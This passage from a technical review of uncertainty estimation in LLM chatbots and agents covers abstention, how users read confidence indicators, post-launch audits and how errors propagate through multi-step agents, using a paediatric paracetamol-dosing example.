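| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 82.8% |

GPT-5 seldom abstained, but it stated lower confidence when it was wrong. Withholding answers with a stated confidence below 0.8 would stop 77% of its errors here, but only 31% of GPT-4o's. The same rule would also withhold many of GPT-5's right answers on ordinary questions, where its average confidence was 0.81. The paper's figures for Llama are inconsistent, because the total it gives for wrong answers, 79.8%, is lower than its figure for confident wrong answers alone.

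The test also doesn't quite measure how models handle missing clinical information, because it removed only the right option and left the description of the patient complete. A model that noticed this had no accurate option to choose. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (2026) offers stronger evidence. Its models could choose "I abstain" but rarely did, even when the researchers hid the question. Still, an explicit option to abstain is worth including, because *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that this option increased safe abstention far more than larger models or better prompts did.

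*Mind the Gap* and *When Confidence Fails* both used exam questions with fixed options, and no clinician acted on a score, so neither shows anything about patient outcomes. A score that ranks answers well could still fail to help if doctors ignored it, or do harm if it delayed urgent treatment. Finding out would take a trial that compares care with and without the score and counts wrong prescriptions, delays and injuries.

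### How people read a confidence indicator

Some systems show the score to users and let them decide what to do. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) examined how this works with ordinary chatbot users in the United States. They interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151.

The interviewees all wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. In the survey, 79% said it was important to know when the chatbot had low confidence in answering health questions, but asking it for a confidence rating was among the least common ways respondents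 checked answers.

In the experiment, each person saw a screenshot of one right or wrong answer about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some screenshots had no indicator, and the others had a confidence label, a percentage, a list of sources or a combination. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for low confidence. Right answers were rated 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The indicator therefore affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did, and both effects were small.

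Once the researchers told people whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, while correctness had a very large one. This is unsurprising, because someone who knows whether an answer is right no longer needs an estimate. The indicator's effect on initial trust still matters to operators, because a parent may not find out that a dose was wrong until after giving it.

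Trust fell further after an error shown with high confidence than after one shown with low confidence. Warren and colleagues take this as a reason to keep indicators cautious. But the experiment measured the change in trust, and people shown high confidence probably started with more, so they may not have ended up with less. The experiment also paired confidence with correctness at random, and nobody had to act on the answer, so it can't show whether a *good* uncertainty score helps people decide. Until someone tests that, a plain instruction such as "Check this dose with a pharmacist" is probably safer for a parent than "62% confident".

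### Monitoring after launch

In the example with 1,000 questions and accurate scores, reviewers see 300 answers and find 60 errors. They don't check the other 700, which might contain the expected 7 errors or, if the model has learned a wrong dose that it repeats every time, 70. Reviewing only flagged answers misses the confident errors that an uncertainty score is worst at catching. It also makes later calibration less reliable, because the only newly graded answers are ones that were already flagged.

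The operator should therefore audit a random sample of low-uncertainty answers. If the chatbot gets 1,000 questions a week, experts could check 100 of the 700 unflagged answers. On average, they would find one error at an error rate of 1%, and five if the rate rose to 5%. An alarm set at four or more errors would give a false alarm in fewer than one week in 50 and would detect the rise in about three weeks out of four. Using the earlier costs, the audit would cost 500 a week and prevent errors costing about 100, so the operator would spend a net 400 a week to check whether the scores still work.

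Auditors should check each answer against a trusted source, not just judge whether it sounds right. It also helps to mix the audited answers into the ordinary review queue, again with the scores hidden. Auditors can add a few known errors to the same queue, without letting them reach users, to measure how many the reviewers miss, which is an input to the cost rule. They should sample rare but dangerous subjects, such as doses for newborns, more heavily than their share of traffic, then weight the results to match real use.

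The operator should retest the system before releasing any change to the model, prompt, temperature, numerical precision or reference texts. Doula and Mühlhäuser's results are a good reason to retest even when the changed setting looks harmless. The operator can keep a standard set of graded questions for these tests, replace some of the questions regularly, and refit the calibration curve and thresholds whenever the results change.

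A model update can also make monitoring look better than it should. If a new model halves the errors that reviewers catch, from 60 to 30, but still makes the same 7 confident errors that they miss, the review queue shrinks and total errors fall, but the share of errors that reach users rises from 10% to 19%. Tan and colleagues' counts suggest that this share rises as models get larger, so the audit sample should not shrink along with the queue.

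When a supplier can change a model without notice, running the same questions every week may be the operator's only way to detect a change. If the share of flagged answers shifts suddenly, something other than the questions has changed, and the operator should retest the old thresholds before relying on them.

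## Tracking uncertainty over many steps

In the examples so far, the chatbot answers a question and a person decides what to do with the answer. In an agent, the model also takes actions, such as searching databases, reading websites, filling in forms and sending messages, and the result of each step becomes the input to the next.

Suppose a parent writes to a clinic's agent, "Please send me the paracetamol dose for my daughter." The family has two daughters, who weigh 15 and 25 kilograms, and the younger one has the fever. The agent takes five steps:

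1. It opens the older daughter's record and reads a weight of 25 kilograms.
2. It looks up the dosing rule, 10 to 15 milligrams per kilogram.
3. It picks 12 milligrams per kilogram and calculates a dose of 300 milligrams.
4. It converts this to 12.5 millilitres of a syrup with 120 milligrams in 5 millilitres.
5. It sends the parent the message "Give 12.5 ml."

Only step 1 is wrong, but the younger child would get 20 milligrams per kilogram. The later steps are correct for the weight they were given, so they carry the error forward. The database could also add errors, such as a weight from last year. The agent could have prevented the error in step 1 by asking one question, but nobody can undo step 5 once the parent has given the dose.

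*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lists five sources of uncertainty in LLM agents. Two of them, unclear requests and missing knowledge, also affect single answers. Agents add unreliable tools and websites, errors that accumulate over the steps, and false agreement between agents that pass messages to each other.

### Multiplying the steps

If 20 steps each succeed 98% of the time and their errors are independent, all 20 succeed in $0.98^{20}$, or 67%, of runs.

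Independence is a poor assumption because later steps use the results of earlier ones. One misread record can make the dose, the volume and the message wrong in the same run. When errors cluster this way, the same number of errors falls in fewer runs, so more runs have none. The success rate would be 98% if all 20 steps always failed together and 60% if no two steps ever failed in the same run. The 67% figure, which assumes independence, is near the bottom of that range and is too low when errors cluster.

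The multiplication is exact if 98% is the chance that a step succeeds *given that every earlier step did*. A step's overall success rate is a different measure because it also counts runs in which an earlier step failed.

Lin and colleagues compared the predicted and actual shares of error-free runs in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores such as putting a clean mug on a desk. For the open model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the steps' overall success rates predicted that 49% of runs would be error-free after 20 steps, but 62% were. After 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual share was 27%.

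The product is also too low when an agent can repair its mistakes. If the agent fixed half of its errors, each step would in effect succeed 99% of the time, and 82% of runs would succeed.

Overconfidence, by contrast, makes the product of the step confidences too high, and it can matter more than dependence between steps. If an agent states 98% confidence at every step but is right 95% of the time, only 36% of 20-step runs succeed. Lin and colleagues tested chains of four mathematics questions and found that overconfidence shifted the product by 0.468, while dependence between the steps shifted it by only 0.048.

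### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in a conversation

Kirchhof and colleagues object to the older terms, aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible), because the same uncertainty can switch between them. The uncertainty in an unclear request changes from aleatoric to epistemic once the agent can ask about it. If the agent decides not to ask which daughter is ill, the uncertainty becomes aleatoric again until the agent thinks of another question. Following earlier work in engineering, they conclude that the choice of label mostly depends on which uncertainties someone intends to reduce.

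They propose research on three topics instead:

- Underspecification, where the user has left out a detail or hasn't made the task itself clear.
- Interactive learning, meaning how an agent chooses follow-up questions that help with the current conversation, and when it should stop asking.
- Richer output, which tells the user what the possibilities are and what would decide between them. In the example, the agent could write, "7.5 ml for your younger daughter, 12.5 ml for the older one. Which is it for?"

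The best reply is that the old terms work if they refer to a fixed moment and a fixed list of actions. The doubt about the daughter is reducible only if the agent may ask a question, so there is no contradiction. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* similarly widens epistemic uncertainty to cover more than the model's parameters. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves accept that the terms are useful in training, for example when choosing which examples to label, and that a number is better than an explanation when another program has to act on the uncertainty.

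This reply answers the objection to the definitions, but it doesn't help the agent much. Asking the parent and searching a database both reduce uncertainty, and the agent still has to choose between them.

### A score for each step, combined by weights

The simplest approach gives each step $t$ an uncertainty score $u_t$ and takes a weighted average:

$$U = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t u_t, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t = 1$$

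Suppose the score is 0.40 for the choice of record and 0.05 for each of the other four steps. The result depends heavily on the rule for combining them:

| Rule | Score for the run |
|---|---|
| Last step only | 0.05 |
| Plain average | 0.12 |
| Average with half the weight on step 1 | 0.23 |
| Most uncertain step | 0.40 |
| Chance of at least one error, if independent | 0.51 |
| Sum | 0.60 |

A plain average dilutes a doubtful step in a long run, just as it dilutes a doubtful token in a long answer. Adding 20 more routine steps, each with an uncertainty of 0.05, would lower the average from 0.12 to 0.06. Some methods, such as SAUP, instead use labelled runs to learn how much weight to give each step.

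Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, tested plain averages of two token-probability scores and of stated confidence. They used GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on retail and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The AUROC for predicting failure ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. In telecom, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones.

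They also point out that these rules don't account for information the agent gathers during a run. If the agent asks which daughter the parent means, the extra step raises the sum, even though a wrong dose has become much less likely.

Multiplying confidences has a related problem, because the product shrinks as a run gets longer. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, replaced GPT-5.1's real confidences in ALFWorld with random numbers. Their product still had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.90 to 0.96 for the real confidences. Failed runs in ALFWorld are longer, so the score mostly reflected the number of steps.

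### Passing uncertainty along the dependencies

A second approach keeps track of which steps use which results. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, designed a rule for groups of agents that pass messages, but it also fits the steps of a single run. If $u_t$ is the chance that step $t$ introduces an error of its own, the chance that its result is wrong is

$$r_t = 1 - (1-u_t)\prod_{p}\big(1-\alpha_{pt}\,r_p\big)$$

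The product covers every earlier step $p$ whose result step $t$ uses, and $\alpha_{pt}$ is the chance that step $t$ accepts a wrong result from step $p$ without correcting it.

In the dosing example, step 3 uses steps 1 and 2, step 4 uses step 3, and step 5 uses step 4. The table compares an agent that accepts everything ($\alpha = 1$) with one that compares the weight with the patient's age at step 3, and so accepts a wrong weight only 20% of the time:

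| Step | Own uncertainty | Accepts everything | Checks the weight at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the record | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2. Look up the rule | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3. Calculate the dose | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| 4. Convert to millilitres | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 5. Send the message | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.25 |

Step 5 looks safe by itself, but its message has about an even chance of being wrong. The rule also ignores uncertainty in steps that don't affect the message. If the agent had looked up the clinic's opening hours with an uncertainty of 0.30 and never used them, the final score would still be 0.51, but the chance of an error anywhere in the run would rise to 0.66.

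Liu and colleagues give a real example in which three agents answered a word problem and a fourth combined their answers. The fourth followed the two wrong answers and largely dismissed the right one. Its own uncertainty was 0.10, and the rule raised it to 0.469.

In tests on mathematics, medicine and code, the rule improved the AUROC for the final answer in most settings, by a median of about 7%. The largest gains included a rise from 0.600 to 0.791 for Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on medical questions. The agents' self-reported acceptance scores added little. With every $\alpha$ set to 1, the medical AUROC was still 0.785, so nearly all of the gain came from counting earlier uncertainty at all. The rule treats incoming errors as independent, so it can count one error twice if it arrives by two routes.

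RUPA, the method of Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, builds the graph of dependencies automatically. It links each step to earlier ones by relations such as repetition, feedback from a tool or continuing a line of reasoning. Each link has a weight $w_{pt}$, which depends on the relation and shrinks by a fifth for every extra step back. Leaving out a term for drifting from the goal, the inherited uncertainty is

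$$G_t = \frac{\sum_p w_{pt}\,R_p}{\sum_p w_{pt}}$$

where $R_p$ is the score already stored at step $p$. At step 3 of the dosing run, suppose the stored scores are 0.40 for the record and 0.05 for the rule. With the default link strengths of 0.65 for continued reasoning and 0.35 for the step immediately before, the weights are 0.52 and 0.35, and $G$ is 0.26. RUPA then mixes in 30% of a running average of past scores, here 0.20, and adds the step's own 0.05, for a total of 0.29. The total can exceed 1, so it can rank runs but is not a probability.

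Ma and colleagues compared RUPA with five other methods on customer service, command-line work and general questions that require tools. The table gives average AUROCs:

| Model | Token entropy | Best other method | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.559 | 0.608 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.579 | 0.629 | 0.645 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.711 | 0.761 | 0.780 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.806 | 0.842 | 0.861 |
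| GPT-oss-120B | 0.492 | 0.567 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.666 | 0.694 | 0.718 |

RUPA had the best average for every model, but by only 0.01 to 0.05, and the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of method. It also lost some individual comparisons, such as customer service with GPT-oss-120B, where it scored 0.577 against 0.716 for an earlier method, UProp. The best evidence for the graph comes from replacing its links with random ones. For MiniMax, this lowered the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681, about as much as removing the graph did.

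### Separating an unclear request from an uncertain action

Neither approach shows why step 1 is uncertain. A score of 0.40 could mean that the database is hard to search or that the request is unclear. Matsnev therefore has the agent write two numbers at each step: the uncertainty of the request, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing), and its confidence in the next action. If the first number reaches 0.5, the agent has to ask for clarification.

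In the dosing run, the agent might rate its uncertainty about the request at 0.8 and its confidence in opening a record at 0.95. It would ask which daughter is ill, learn that it is the younger one, and calculate a dose of 180 milligrams, or 7.5 millilitres. But if the family had only one daughter and her weight on file was outdated, the request would be clear, and this method would probably miss the error.

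Matsnev tested five models on 100 tasks in ALFWorld and 100 in a simulated online shop. Half of the requests lacked a detail, as in "put a mug somewhere". The measure was F1, which combines the share of unclear tasks on which the agent asked a question with the share of its questions that were needed. Average F1 was 0.68 in ALFWorld and 0.46 in the shop, compared with 0.39 and 0.18 for an agent that gave only one confidence score.

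These gains are less impressive compared with always asking, which would give an F1 of 0.67 because half of the requests were unclear. The new method matched that score in ALFWorld but did much worse in the shop, where it chose correctly whether to ask about half the time. GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on only about a tenth of the shop's unclear requests.

The extra questions in the prompt may also lower the success rate. Across all tasks and models, it was 28.6% with one confidence score and 27.0% with the new method. Matsnev suggests that answering the questions used up reasoning the agents needed for the task, but a difference this small could partly be noise.

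### What happens to confidence during a run

Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely they were to succeed in the end. One set of runs used HotpotQA, whose questions require several searches, with a limit of six steps. The other used ALFWorld, with a limit of 50. The gaps in the table are the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence:

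| Model and task | Runs | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 300 | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 300 | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 512 | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 416 | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four agents became more overconfident towards the end. This is partly because successful runs finish early, so most runs still going are failing, and the agents didn't lower their forecasts enough to reflect this. Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts.

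Calibration error averaged over all steps can hide overconfidence in the late steps. For Qwen2.5-32B, a standard correction curve cut the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. An operator should therefore check calibration separately for early and late steps.

The operator should also compare any score with a baseline that uses only the number of steps so far. In ALFWorld, this step counter had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for stated confidence. Llama's stated confidence was therefore worse than random ranking. On HotpotQA, stated confidence did somewhat better than the counter, so the result depends on the task.

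### Which methods work with commercial models

Taking ten samples at each of 20 steps requires 200 generations instead of 20. Repeating whole runs is worse, because a second run would send the parent a second message. An operator can safely repeat a run only in a copy of the system where the actions have no real effect.

Token-probability methods need only one run, but many commercial models no longer return token probabilities. All six methods that Ma and colleagues compared, including RUPA, need these probabilities, so the tests used open models. Oh and colleagues conclude that neither resampling nor token probabilities suit most leading models in long tasks.

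The remaining methods work from the text of a single run. They include Matsnev's two scores and, when it starts from stated confidence, Liu and colleagues' propagation rule. The agent's overconfidence carries over to both.

### Where to check before an irreversible action

High confidence in the final step is weak evidence that the whole run is correct, because it usually applies only to that step. For example, "Give 12.5 ml" follows almost with certainty from a dose of 300 milligrams, even if that dose is wrong for the child.

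Agents can state high confidence in early errors. In ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues used a planning program to find the first step that took an agent further from its goal. On average, this step came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen and a fifth for Llama, and both models stated about 85% confidence in it. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent later recovered the lost progress, but no more than one in ten succeeded. Based on the paper's totals, about 78% of Qwen's runs without such an error succeeded. Harder tasks probably explain some of the difference, but the agents also used up steps recovering from the error.

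The agent should therefore resolve a doubt before other steps depend on it. The dosing agent should ask which daughter is ill before it opens a record. It should check again immediately before step 5, the last point at which an error can be corrected without consequences. This second check must cover the inputs, because recalculating 12 times 25 would only confirm the wrong dose. Asking the parent, "Is this for your older daughter, who weighs 25 kilograms?" would expose the error and would also catch an outdated weight.

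The program that sends the message should enforce this check by blocking any dose until the parent has confirmed the child's identity and weight. If the agent could skip the check when its confidence was high, it would skip it for many of the errors that matter.

Lin and colleagues recommend judging a check by how much it improves the expected outcome, and not only by the risk of failure. Suppose the message has a 51% chance of being wrong, a wrong dose causes a loss of 100, and a check causes a loss of 5. If a check before the message is sent prevents 90% of the harm, it is worth 0.51 × 0.9 × 100 − 5, or about 41. An hour later, the risk of error is still 51%, but the parent has probably given the dose, so a check might prevent only 10% of the harm and be worth about 0.1.
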